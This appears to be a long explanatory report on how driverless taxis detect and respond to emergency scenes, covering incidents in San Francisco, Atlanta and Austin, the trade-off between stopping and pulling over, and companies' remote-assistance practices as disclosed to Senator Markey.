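A parked fire engine with its lights flashing is easy to detect, but it is harder to tell whether traffic is allowed to pass. The crew may be helping someone indoors while the street stays open, or they may have closed it. An engine parked at an odd angle may be shielding firefighters from traffic, but the software could misclassify it as a badly parked lorry that the car should go round.

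The smaller signs are hard to detect. Tape and fallen wires are so thin that lidar beams may miss them, and a distant camera may capture them in only a few pixels. A hose forms a low ridge across the road when full of water but lies almost flat when empty, and in October 2023 Cruise was still working on recognising empty hoses. Smoke can scatter a lidar beam and look like a solid object, or hide a real one. The software also has to ignore harmless clutter such as blowing litter, or the car would brake constantly, but a sagging strip of tape can look much like litter.

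Training data is also scarce. *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* (Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel, 2024) says that engineers rarely train vehicles on unusual events, because collecting data on the road is slow and tends to miss improbable but serious events. Emergency scenes also vary much more than objects such as stop signs, since the street, vehicles and arrangement of hose differ from one fire to the next.

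The clues to a closed emergency scene mean most in combination. Suppose that one block in 10,000 has such a scene at any moment, and that a parked fire engine multiplies the odds of a closure by 200. The odds are still only about 1 to 50. If people in uniform standing in the road multiply the odds by 20, they rise to 2 to 5, a probability of about 29 per cent. Tape across the road might multiply them by 20 again, to 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the clues as independent, which real clues are not. But the example illustrates how a car could detect the engine and the people correctly, miss the tape, and still conclude that the road was probably open.

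### Wires in San Francisco, a standoff in Atlanta

On the night of 21 March 2023, two empty Cruise cars drove through yellow caution tape and onto overhead wires that a storm had brought down in San Francisco's Nob Hill, ABC7 News reported. One car caught a wire and dragged it up the rest of the block. The cars stopped only after driving through a second line of tape and some sandwich boards, according to a San Francisco Chronicle account excerpted in Slashdot's *Driverless Taxis are Causing More 'Disruptions', San Francisco Officials Complain*. Cruise staff had to reverse the tangled car half a block by hand to take the tension off the wire.

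The cars failed to recognise the wires, but nobody was hurt because the city's transport agency had already cut the power. Cruise said that some of its cars had "briefly entered" areas with fallen trees or power lines, and that some had been able to drive on unaided. Driving through two lines of tape suggests that the software either could not detect tape reliably or did not treat it as a reason to stop, although missing only the first could have been due to the light or the angle. Cruise later said that it had improved its detection of tape and fire hoses during 2023.

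Nearly three years later, on 17 February 2026, a Waymo carrying a passenger drove into a police standoff on Cheshire Bridge Road in Atlanta. It passed several marked police cars and stopped in the middle of the scene, according to *Waymo Robotaxi Stalls in Police Standoff After Recall of 2,000 Vehicles*. An officer switched off the automated driving system, and roadside staff took the car away.

Atlanta's police had anticipated this in a six-page procedure for dealing with Waymo's cars, which they adopted in 2025, according to Hoodline's *Atlanta Cops Get Six-Page Playbook For Reining In Waymo Robotaxis* (2026). The procedure, quoted by Axios (2026), warns that "Waymo may not be able to recognize crime scene tape across the roadway". It tells officers who close a road for a significant time to ask for an electronic exclusion zone or park a patrol car to keep vehicles out. A car across the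 road works because the software only has to recognise an obstacle, not a crime scene. But it takes up a patrol car when the police may have none to spare.

In December 2025, *Waymo Robotaxi Drives Into Active Crime Scene In L.A* (Reynolds, 2025) described an incident before the one in Atlanta, in which a Waymo drove into an arrest in Los Angeles while officers had their guns drawn and a suspect was on the ground. Entering an armed police operation adds a danger that stalling at a fire does not, because the passenger may end up in the line of fire.

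Human drivers also misread emergency scenes. In April 2026, a person driving a Waymo in London broke through police tape at the site of a double stabbing and narrowly missed a police car, according to OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Taxi Disrupts London Crime Scene During Testing* (2026). One driver's carelessness does not make the software's record acceptable.

### What "functional insufficiency" means

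The phrase "functional insufficiency" in NHTSA's July letter comes from the safety standard ISO 21448, where it covers two kinds of weakness, according to Koopman and Widen. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the designers' requirements that leaves the system without proper instructions for some situation. A performance insufficiency is a limit on the system's technical abilities, such as a sensor's inability to see round a corner. Either weakness leads to dangerous behaviour in particular circumstances, called triggering conditions.

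At Turk and Polk, the triggering condition was a fire engine in the oncoming lane that came out from behind a building. The late forecast looks like a performance insufficiency. The decision not to slow down more for a siren when the vehicle was out of sight was probably a gap in the specification, since Cruise changed it within weeks. The Atlanta case could be either. The software may have missed the tape and the significance of the police cars, or it may have detected them but had no rule that the road was closed. An outsider cannot tell which, and the remedy depends on it, because a new rule will not help a car that cannot detect the tape.

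The alternative view is that emergency scenes are edge cases, rare variations on ordinary driving that a company has to learn one at a time. Saffary and colleagues take roughly this approach to unusual hazards in general. They propose cataloguing the elements that cause trouble and combining them in simulation, which is cheaper and safer than waiting for each combination to occur on the road. Cruise's October 2023 list of improvements, which covered hoses, then empty hoses, tape and double-parked fire engines, also reads like a series of lessons from individual incidents. TTNews reported that many of the improvements appeared to answer specific complaints in San Francisco's filing against the company.

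Working this way makes practical sense because software cannot reliably detect an empty hose until engineers have given it examples, and nobody can list every possible scene in advance. But it is hard to call emergencies rare when Cruise itself counted more than 168,000 interactions with emergency vehicles in San Francisco in the first seven months of 2023, or about 800 a day. Similarly, Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, says in the Miami Herald's *Waymo brings traffic to a standstill in major American city* that about 95 per cent of the situations in which autonomous vehicles disengage or crash are routine for humans. His figure is a rough estimate from an interview, and he complains that companies do not release the raw data needed to check such claims.

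Fixing one signal at a time may not work reliably either. A stopped American school bus is much easier to specify than a fire scene, because it shows flashing red lights and a standard stop arm. Waymo said it had finished installing software to keep its vehicles from passing stopped buses on 17 November 2025. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the known incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. This suggests that one update did not end the problem, though it does not prove that the update was useless, because Waymo's fleet also grew over that period and more people were watching for violations.

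The disagreement is partly about when engineers should learn of dangerous scenarios. ISO 21448 already calls for repeated testing to discover them until the remaining risk is reasonable. Koopman and Widen point out that the standard also assumes engineers can learn enough before they deploy the vehicle. In San Francisco, engineers learned much of this after deployment, from vehicles that had obstructed the fire department.

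NHTSA has the better argument on the main point. A company can be certain that its cars will come across fires, even though it cannot foresee the layout of each one. It can therefore require them to respond cautiously to any street that shows several signs of an emergency, such as by slowing early and taking another route, even if the software has not identified every object. The letter is less helpful on what counts as adequate performance. It gave developers no test to pass, and it named no incidents or companies, as Shepardson noted in *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*.

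### Digital alerts from emergency vehicles

Autonomous cars could recognise emergency vehicles more easily if those vehicles broadcast their positions, which they can do by direct radio or through a central service.

With direct radio, a fire engine repeatedly transmits its location, speed and heading to nearby vehicles. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (Krecht, Budai and colleagues, 2023) describes a short-range system that uses a reserved band around 5.9 gigahertz, and an alternative that uses mobile phone technology. Sharing data tells a car about objects that its own sensors cannot see. The drawbacks are the short-range system's limited range, message formats too rigid for some kinds of sensor data, and the lack of a generally accepted standard for connecting everything. The fire engine and the car also both need compatible equipment.

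A central service collects the position of each emergency vehicle over the mobile network and passes on alerts. HAAS Alert sells such a service, called Safety Cloud, and demonstrated its alerts to California's regulator at the August 2023 hearing. Cleveland was fitting Safety Cloud to 36 fire department vehicles in June 2026, according to FireRescue1's *Cleveland fire trucks to alert drivers through navigation apps* (2026). The alerts reach drivers through apps such as Apple Maps and Waze. A robotaxi company could feed similar alerts directly into its route planning.

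Dispatchers can also warn the companies directly. By October 2023, San Francisco's emergency services were emailing Cruise about scenes to avoid, and dispatchers could phone the company at any hour. Waymo gave dispatch centres an email address for the same purpose. The city also publishes text alerts. One that Nicholson and colleagues showed at the hearing told people to avoid the area around Octavia and Oak streets because of a fire. Someone has to write each message before it can be sent, and the company then has to decide which streets in "the area" to treat as closed.

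Direct radio would probably have been most useful at Turk and Polk, where the car could have learned the fire engine's position and speed while the building still hid it. A central service would have to be very quick to do the same, because an engine travelling at 40 miles per hour would be about 36 metres from the position shown in an alert that arrived two seconds late.

Alerts would have helped less in the other cases. On the day the wires came down in Nob Hill, the city warned people about extreme wind and told them to drive carefully, but named no streets. In Atlanta, transmitters on the patrol cars could have shown the Waymo where the police were, but not which part of the road they had closed. A hose can extend far from its fire engine, and responders can put up tape before anyone updates a map. Police may also prefer not to broadcast their positions during an armed standoff.

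The other limitation is coverage. Cleveland's 36 vehicles all belong to one department, and an ambulance from a neighbouring town may have no transmitter. Until nearly every emergency vehicle has one, the absence of an alert will not mean that the road is clear, and robotaxis will still need to detect sirens, lights and tape themselves.

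## Deciding whether to stop, pull over or keep moving

A car that detects a siren or a possible road closure usually has to react before its software is certain what is happening. It can stop, pull over to the kerb, creep forward, reverse, turn round or leave by another street. A human driver picks one of these in a second or two, but software needs different information for each, and much of it may be missing on a street full of fire engines.

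| Option | What the software has to get right | How it can go wrong near responders |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Room to brake | Blocks the route |
| Stop at the kerb | A free space, with no cyclist alongside | Blocks a ramp, a hydrant or a station door |
| Creep forward | The position of nearby people and equipment | Brings the car closer to a crew at work |
| Reverse | What is behind the car, including low objects | Runs over a hose or a firefighter |
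| Turn round | The width of the street and any oncoming traffic | Leaves the car across both lanes if the turn fails |
| Leave by another street | Which streets are open | Takes the car into a closed area |

Companies keep the details of their planning software private, but a common design generates many candidate paths several times a second. It discards any that break a fixed rule, such as a minimum distance from people, and scores the rest on crash risk, legality, progress and comfort. The car follows the path with the best score. When the software's estimates of its surroundings become less certain, the estimated crash risk of every moving path rises, because the car might hit something its sensors missed, while the score for stopping barely changes. The car can therefore stop in a traffic lane even if no engineer wrote a rule for it to stop when uncertain.

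Stopping, pulling over and continuing to drive have all caused problems, or could easily do so. In June 2022 a driverless Cruise car drove through a stop sign towards Engine 9, which was answering a call, and stopped in the middle of the junction. The officer complained in a report to the San Francisco Fire Department that the car's position had made the situation unsafe. Pulling over is better but can still cause trouble. During severe weather in Austin, several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp, according to Tandon and colleagues.

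In October 2025, a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water, a fire battalion chief later told the city council. Even a short move to a better place can confuse people. Tandon and colleagues list a 2022 case in which San Francisco police stopped a driverless car for having no headlights on at night. When the officer walked away, the car moved forward, then stopped again and switched on its hazard lights. It may have been heading for a safer stopping place, but anyone watching could have thought it was driving off.

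### Why stopping in the lane usually wins

Stopping in the lane requires little more than working brakes. A stationary car cannot run anyone over, and stopping gives the software or a remote assistant time to work out what is happening. Tandon and colleagues accept that this makes sense when a sensor fails or bad weather blinds it. They object to the assumption that everyone else can adapt to a stationary car. Most drivers can, but the crew of a wide ambulance on a narrow street may not be able to.

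Engineers also improve what they measure. Software that stops more readily will tend to look safer in crash counts, which don't include blocked ambulances.

Companies also risk less blame if the car stays still. If a robotaxi moves and hits a firefighter, the company has to answer for its software's manoeuvre. If the car stays still and an ambulance has to go round the block, it is very hard to prove that the delay harmed anyone. If another driver hits the stopped car from behind, that driver will often get the blame.

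Stopping also carries some crash risk. Rear-end collisions made up 58 per cent of the autonomous vehicle crashes that companies reported to California's DMV between 2018 and 2022, according to research cited by the California State Assembly. The figure does not show how many followed an unnecessary stop, since cars also get hit while waiting at red lights. Regulators already had a way to count crashes, and NHTSA investigated Cruise after its cars braked too hard out of excessive caution, leading to crashes. It closed the case in August 2024 after the company issued a software recall.

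### Austin, 1 March 2026

The Austin shooting happened near Buford's, a beer garden on West Sixth Street, and killed three victims and the gunman. The Austin Chronicle reported that officials reviewed the emergency response at a joint meeting of two city council committees on 29 April.

The first 911 call came in at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, said Roger Patterson, a commander in the Austin-Travis County ambulance service. The ambulance took another route.

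A bystander's video, described in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, shows the car inching forward as a police car pulls up behind it. An officer gets out and talks to the company through the car's speaker. After at least a minute, the car drives into a parking garage. Axios does not say who was driving, but the Texas Tribune reported that the officer took over and drove the car there within a minute and a half of arriving. That fits the ambulance service's statement that the officer "was able to quickly move the vehicle".

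A larger obstruction followed a few streets away and received much less attention. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets. They then reported four to five Waymos queued at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances held up behind them. Police and firefighters used hand signals to try to send the cars south. They kept trying for several minutes, through several traffic light cycles, battalion chief Matt Holmes told the committees. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff.

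Captain Christa Stedman, the ambulance service's spokesperson, said early on that the delay had no significant effect on patients, but she was talking about one car that had briefly interfered with one ambulance. At the April hearing, officials again said that the blockage on Nueces had not affected patients. Neither statement was specifically about the queue at Guadalupe, which lasted longer and held up more than one ambulance. There is no evidence that this queue harmed anyone, but the statements about Nueces don't rule it out.

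Waymo confirmed to Axios that the car on Nueces was on its way to pick up a passenger near the shooting. Nobody from the company attended the hearing. Waymo told the Chronicle that it had already answered officials' questions and given them a "detailed and confidential overview", including planned improvements to its emergency procedures. The public therefore still does not know whether the car stopped because of the siren, the police, people in the road or something else.

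Whatever the reason, there was a better place to stop on the street. The car could still move, since it was inching forward, and the garage was close enough for the officer to reach within 90 seconds of arriving, including the time spent talking to the company. Creeping may have been the worst choice, because the car stayed in the ambulance's way without getting anywhere useful.

The problem was different at Guadalupe, where the cars waited even though responders had told them where to go and the traffic light must have been green for part of that time. Waiting was the wrong choice, although the software may have rated it as the cautious one.

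### Blocked fire stations

Stopping in front of a fire station door is especially bad because it can delay any call the station answers, while stopping mid-block delays only the emergency vehicles using that street. Kerr (2023), in *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars*, reported on both blocked firehouse driveways and blocked streets.

The longer a vehicle stays in the way, the more likely it is to delay a response. An eight-minute obstruction, like the one at the Powell Street station in June 2023, may do no harm if nobody calls, but a call is more likely in a busy district. According to Nicholson and colleagues, San Francisco's Engine 3, the busiest in the United States, answers about 9,100 calls a year, or slightly more than one an hour. If calls came at random and the engine was always in its station, a car that blocked the door for eight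 minutes would have about a 13 per cent chance of delaying a call. For an engine with a third as many calls, the chance would still be between 4 and 5 per cent.

Blocked fire station driveways should also be one of the easiest problems to fix. Fire stations have fixed locations, so a company can mark their driveways on its maps and program its cars to leave a gap there, even in a queue of traffic. The software does not have to recognise a siren or a fire engine.

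Fire chief Patrick Rabbitt complained about blocked stations in April 2026. Mayor Daniel Lurie sounded more positive in July, telling ABC7 San Francisco that the city had "seen improvements over the last couple of years", though the companies needed to do better. They could both be right if Lurie was comparing 2026 with the worst months of 2023 and Rabbitt with the quieter period after Cruise left. There is no way to check this without a monthly count of station blockages.

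Fire department spokesman Mariano Elias told ABC7 that engines have ended up nose to nose with Waymos that had detected the siren but stopped where they were. The crew then drives around the car if there is room. Better siren detection will not help if cars respond by stopping without first moving aside.

### The case for stopping

The best argument for stopping is that it still works when the software is wrong about its surroundings, whereas pulling over and continuing to drive both require accurate perception. A car that cannot tell whether the shape beside it is a firefighter should not try to drive past.

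The case of a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian on 2 October 2023 supports this argument. A human hit-and-run driver threw the pedestrian into the path of the robotaxi, which braked hard but also hit the pedestrian, and stopped. Koopman and Widen write that the robotaxi then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled towards the side of the road. The pedestrian ended up almost entirely under the rear of the car.

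The software was moving the car to get it out of the traffic lane, which is what cities ask of a stopped robotaxi. That would have been sensible in almost any other situation, but Koopman and Widen argue that a vehicle that has just hit someone should not move until it has located that person.

In the California State Assembly's account of the October crash, the driverless car had already stopped, and the further harm came from moving again. Some descriptions wrongly attribute that harm to stopping. The text of Tandon and colleagues' survey, for example, describes a case of a pedestrian pinned under a driverless car in which the car judged the situation unsafe and caused more harm by stopping suddenly. The crash is often cited in debates about stopping, but it is evidence against pulling over automatically after a collision and provides little evidence against stopping in general.

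Other cars have also moved when they should have stayed put. At a fire in January 2023, a San Francisco firefighter had to break a Cruise car's window to stop it. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* that the Waymo that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles in November 2026 had failed to recognise their blockade. Nobody was hurt, but a car that treats a blockade as slow traffic to overtake can hit whatever the officers are protecting.

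A stationary car is also predictable. Firefighters can run a hose round it without having to keep checking whether it is about to reverse over their equipment. If the software keeps trying different ways out, the crew has to watch the car while fighting the fire.

### The case against stopping

Koopman and Widen argue that when an autonomous car stops, it often keeps itself safe at other people's expense. They describe a robotaxi that is "acting in a narrowly safe way by not crashing into things" while causing problems for everyone else on the road. Their "poster child" for this problem is a car that shuts down for safety and then blocks an emergency vehicle.

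Koopman and Widen propose changing what engineers count as safety. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, already counts damage to property and the environment as losses, as well as injury. They would add "negative societal externalities", which would cover an ambulance that has to turn back. They would also require a safe vehicle to respect a set of constraints, instead of only minimising its total risk.

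Koopman and Widen give the hypothetical example of automated driving that reduces road deaths overall but kills more emergency responders at roadside crashes. A company that looked only at total deaths would call this an improvement. Under Koopman and Widen's approach, the public could still reject it, because a gain for motorists would not entitle the company to put responders in more danger.

Koopman and Widen suggest that a car should pull out of the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren or lights on is nearby, whatever the software estimates the risk of a collision to be. With a fixed rule, the planning software cannot leave the car stopped in front of a fire engine because the estimated crash risk has risen slightly. But the rule needs an exception for a car that has hit someone, because the arrival of a fire engine could otherwise make it move with the injured person underneath.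 Koopman and Widen's comments on the Cruise crash suggest they would accept this exception.

Tandon and colleagues put more weight on the extra work for responders, who make decisions within seconds and then have to call a company or switch off a car. They want people to be able to influence the car's plan during an incident by gesture, speech or remote guidance, instead of leaving the car to follow a rigid rule. Their examples illustrate the problem well but cannot show how common it is, because they collected cases in which stopping had gone wrong and, as they acknowledge, their sample is small. Stops that prevent collisions rarely make the news, so a collection of reported incidents will make stopping look worse than it is.

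The default also makes it easy for anyone to use robotaxis to block a street. The State Assembly notes that activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a car can tell when stopping will put it in someone's way. Stopping is a strong default for a car that can't tell, because obstructions are rare and collisions can kill. Stopping in front of an ambulance is much harder to justify if the car can tell that it will be in the way. Cars can already detect most nearby sirens, which gives them a good basis for pulling over. They are much worse at recognizing tape, hoses and closed roads, so the case for stopping early is stronger there.

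### Putting numbers on the choice

A simple calculation shows how both sides can be right in different places. Suppose that a car is unsure whether to stay in its lane or move. Stopping is the better choice when

p × H > q × d × v

The left side is the expected harm from moving, where p is the chance that the car hits someone if it moves and H is the average harm from such a collision. The right side is the expected harm from stopping, where q is the chance that the stopped car blocks responders, d is the number of minutes they lose, and v is the harm done by each lost minute. H and v must be in the same unit, and deaths are the simplest.

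The following values are all illustrative. Suppose p is 1 in 100,000 and H is 0.1, meaning that one collision in ten is fatal, which is probably pessimistic for a car moving at walking pace. Suppose also that responders lose two minutes, and that each minute lost causes 0.001 deaths on average. That rate is roughly consistent with survival figures for cardiac arrest if one blocked call in a hundred is an arrest.

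| Situation | Harm from moving | Harm from stopping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary street, q = 1 in 100,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00000002 | Stop |
| Siren close by, q = 0.02 | 0.000001 | 0.00004 | Move |
| Siren close by, people on foot make p 100 times higher | 0.0001 | 0.00004 | Stop |
| Eight minutes outside Engine 3's door, q = 0.13, d = 4 | 0.000001 | 0.0005 | Move |
| Person probably under the car, p close to 1, siren close by | 0.1 | 0.00004 | Stop |

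On the ordinary street, stopping is 50 times less harmful than moving. With a siren close by it is 40 times more harmful, although nothing about the car or its sensors has changed. The two options break even when the chance of blocking responders is 1 in 2,000. When people on foot surround the car, the break-even point rises to 1 in 20. (At the fire station, d is four minutes because a call that comes during an eight-minute blockage will on average come halfway through.)

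The last row describes something like the Cruise crash. Stopping would be better there even if the car was certain to delay an ambulance by two minutes, because that delay would cause an expected 0.002 deaths, compared with about 0.1 from moving. No plausible estimate of the harm from blocking traffic could justify moving a car with a person underneath.

The result in the third row is much less certain. Stopping is better by a factor of only 2.5, and v is little more than a guess. After a mass shooting, when several people may be bleeding heavily, a lost minute could easily be ten times as harmful as on an average call. Moving would then be better by a factor of four. These calculations are most useful for identifying the easy cases and cannot settle a close one.

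A company that leaves obstruction out of its measurements in effect sets v to zero, which makes the right side of the inequality zero. The inequality then favors stopping whenever moving carries any risk, even if the stopped vehicle blocks a fire engine from leaving its station.

The formula leaves out the chance that someone drives into the back of the stopped car. On an ordinary street, this risk could matter far more than the ambulance. If stopping in the lane carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of an equally harmful rear-end crash, that risk would cancel out the whole advantage of not moving. This makes the kerb a better place to stop even when there is no emergency.

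A car can also stop briefly and then move. In the third row, people surround the car and a siren is close by. If the car waits ten seconds while its sensors check each side, and the check brings the collision risk back down to 1 in 100,000, waiting causes about 0.000003 expected deaths and moving causes 0.000001. Together, that is roughly a ninth of the harm from staying for two minutes and less than a twentieth of the harm from moving at once. This only works if the check is reliable. The Cruise car also stopped before it moved, but its software had lost track of the pedestrian it had hit.

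### What a better default would look like

An autonomous vehicle's default response when it is uncertain should depend on context, because any single rule will often be wrong. On a quiet street with no sign of an emergency, the vehicle can stop and wait. When it detects a siren, it should aim to leave the lane before stopping. After any contact with a person, or with an object it cannot identify, it should stay where it is until somebody has checked underneath it.

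Choosing whether to stop, pull over or keep moving requires the software to judge the context just when its judgement is least reliable. Companies can avoid much of this problem by choosing stopping places in advance. During normal driving, the software can keep track of the next place the car could reach outside the traffic lanes, such as a lay-by, a side street or a garage entrance that the company has permission to use. If the software then becomes uncertain, it already has a place to stop and less to work out. Pilots of small aircraft similarly keep a suitable field in mind in case the engine fails.

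The same map can mark places where a car should never choose to stop, such as fire station driveways, ambulance entrances, freeway ramps and streets too narrow for an engine to pass. A company could keep most of this list up to date without any advance in artificial intelligence. Koopman and Widen also suggest that a company keep its cars off a road where one of them has already got stuck. That might have shortened the queue at Sixth and Guadalupe.

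Stopping places chosen in advance will not always be free. Delivery vans fill loading bays, and in a dense city a car may pass several blocks of parked vehicles without finding a gap. The car may do better to continue slowly to the next junction and turn off, if the way ahead is clear and no responder is telling it to stop. The software also has to check a space before using it, because a lay-by that was empty yesterday may now contain an ambulance and a stretcher.

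Rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 require manufacturers to describe how their system reaches a minimal risk condition, and how it brings the car to a controlled stop if it cannot reach one. These descriptions would be more useful if they listed the kinds of places where the car is programmed to stop when possible, because city officials could then compare that list with where the cars actually stop.

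Whatever the default, some cars will still have to stop in a live lane, for instance after losing the sensors they need to reach the kerb. The company can then reduce d, the minutes responders lose, only by making sure that a person can move the car quickly.

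## Getting help from a remote human

At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus picking up pupils on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. The car's software sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

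*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. It is an unusually complete public account of a single request for remote help, although no ambulance was involved. There was no crash, and five human drivers passed the same bus.

### One request, step by step

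Much of the public information about these requests comes from letters that seven companies wrote to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, in February and March 2026. Markey's office released the letters as one file, which begins with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), the reply from Aurora, a company that runs driverless lorries.

The car's software usually sends the request for help. Waymo wrote in its reply that its cars request help when a situation is ambiguous and more context might be useful, even if the car could confidently continue. Tesla's assistants also respond to calls from passengers. Motional's cars have normally stopped or slowed almost to a stop before they send a request.

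Waymo's system then looks for an available assistant who has passed a test for that type of request. An Event Response Team of senior staff, all in the United States, handles collisions and dealings with the police.

Remote assistants can see and hear different things depending on the company. Zoox's assistants can access the software's visual and audio information and its planned next action. Motional's assistants can see through the outside cameras and sensors but get no sound from the cabin. Tesla's assistants can talk with passengers.

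In the simplest cases, a remote assistant answers yes or no, or checks whether anyone is still in the car. The assistant can also approve a plan the software has proposed or suggest a different path. Motional gives the example of telling a car to change lanes twice to get around a blocked pick-up area.

The software checks the advice against what the car's sensors detect at that moment, and can reject or delay it. In one of Waymo's demonstration videos, a car waits for a cyclist to pass before following the path an assistant suggested. The assistant then returns to a pool to wait for the next request, which may come from any car in the fleet.

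Waymo says a request is answered in "a matter of seconds" on average. Transmission takes only about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of this, as the median delay each way is about 150 milliseconds for the company's American centres and 250 for those abroad. The rest is the time it takes to find an assistant and for the assistant to look at the scene and reply. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, Motional leaves the car where it has stopped and may send field staff. The wait is then likely to be minutes, as it was for Cruise and Waymo in 2023.

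In the school bus case, the car was right to wait and the remote human's advice was wrong. All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but this check seems to work mainly by looking for collisions. The path past the bus was probably clear, so the software had no reason to reject the advice. The check can stop a car from driving into a cyclist, but it is poorly suited to catching a wrong answer to a question the software could not resolve itself.

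The check may also be weaker where a car most needs help. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) consider an assistant who tells the software it can drive through an area where it has detected an object. The software may then disregard the object, so nobody can rely on it to avoid a collision there. Shi and colleagues conclude that the assistant must keep watching until the car is back within its normal limits. At a fire, the object might be a hose the assistant has mistaken for a shadow.

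### Advice or driving

Companies insist that remote assistance is different from remote driving. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two by how the vehicle uses the person's input. The person is driving if their input goes straight to the steering, accelerator or brakes, and assisting if it feeds into perception or planning, because the software is still driving. The distinction doesn't depend on the person's equipment. An assistant could turn a steering wheel to show how they would handle a dark patch on the road, and the software could treat this as a hint that the patch is only a shadow.

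| | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives | The software | The remote driver |
| Who avoids collisions | The software, within its operating domain | The remote driver, perhaps with software support |
| Whether the person must keep watching | Only if their advice takes the car outside its domain | Yes |
| Effect of a delay | Advice arrives late, and the software checks it against the current scene | The car is further along the road than the picture shows |
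| Effect of a lost signal | The software carries on or pulls over | The vehicle has to bring itself to a stop |

Of the seven companies, only Tesla said that its staff may drive a car remotely on the road, and it described this as a last resort. The car must be stationary or almost stationary when the remote driver takes over, and cannot go faster than 10 mph. The purpose is to move a badly placed car, such as one blocking an ambulance, without waiting for a responder or a field worker.

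Waymo said it has never used remote driving. Its Event Response Team does have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, from the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Whether it counts as remote driving under Shi and colleagues' test depends on whether the command goes to the planning software or directly to the controls, which Waymo did not explain. Moving one car length, which takes about six seconds at 2 mph, would often let an ambulance through on a city street, but Waymo reserves the tool for fast roads.

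Remote driving is much more sensitive to delay. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous. In that time, a car covers four metres at 30 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph, enough to reach a firefighter who looked clear of it on the screen. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that an irregular delay is worse than a steady one. This is presumably because a driver can learn to allow for a constant lag.

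A more detailed picture also takes longer to arrive. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FleetAgent*, timed messages over a public 5G network. About 25 megabytes of raw camera images took 800 to 1,000 milliseconds, while a 40-kilobyte summary of the road layout, nearby objects and the car's planned path took 80 to 200. Companies can avoid the longest of these delays by compressing their video, but compression may remove the small details, such as tape, that the software has already missed.

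### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to the companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote staff, including where they worked, how the companies trained them and how often they stepped in. His office published the findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The table combines the companies' letters with what they later told Markey's staff.

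| Company | Where assistants work | Driving licence | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140; worst case 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | US, except a few staff with a physical disability | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US, held for at least three years | Not given |
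| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | US | Worst case 333 |

Markey's office focused on Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of its assistants. It argued that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing an American test and that distance adds delay. Waymo replied that it trains these assistants in local road rules and gives the most complex tasks to its American team.

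The school bus case gives little support to the complaint about overseas staff, because NTSB placed the assistant in Michigan. Markey's office asked whether the assistant had held an American licence and whether a slow connection had played a part. But the stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so a picture delayed by a fraction of a second should have shown them. An extra tenth of a second each way also matters very little to an ambulance stuck behind a stationary car. The missing figure from Tesla is more serious, because Tesla is the company that allows remote driving.

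Training and working hours also vary by company. Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. Waymo tests its assistants on each type of request, using replays of real events, and retests them every six months. It also withdraws an assistant's certificate immediately after a mistake. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked in a shift of under eight hours, while Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts. Every company said it has measures against fatigue or drug use, but no federal standard sets a minimum for training or rest.

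None of the seven companies would say how often their remote staff step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its software drives, since the software resolves the vast majority of them before an assistant answers. May Mobility said its rate was changing constantly, and that companies count sessions so differently that a comparison could mislead. Nuro cited security and privacy as well as commercial secrecy. Aurora said only that the frequency "varies", and Tesla left the question out of its numbered answers.

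The argument about comparability is fair, but a common definition would solve it. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding the figure from regulators, because they routinely handle confidential data.

A few figures have come out anyway. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent, thanks to better software. The mix has changed, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen. In its first letter to the companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cited a former Waymo remote worker who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene around 30 times a day. Over an eight-hour shift, that would be once every 16 minutes. Waymo had publicly reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two figures may measure different things, and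 both are too old to be a good guide to the current fleet.

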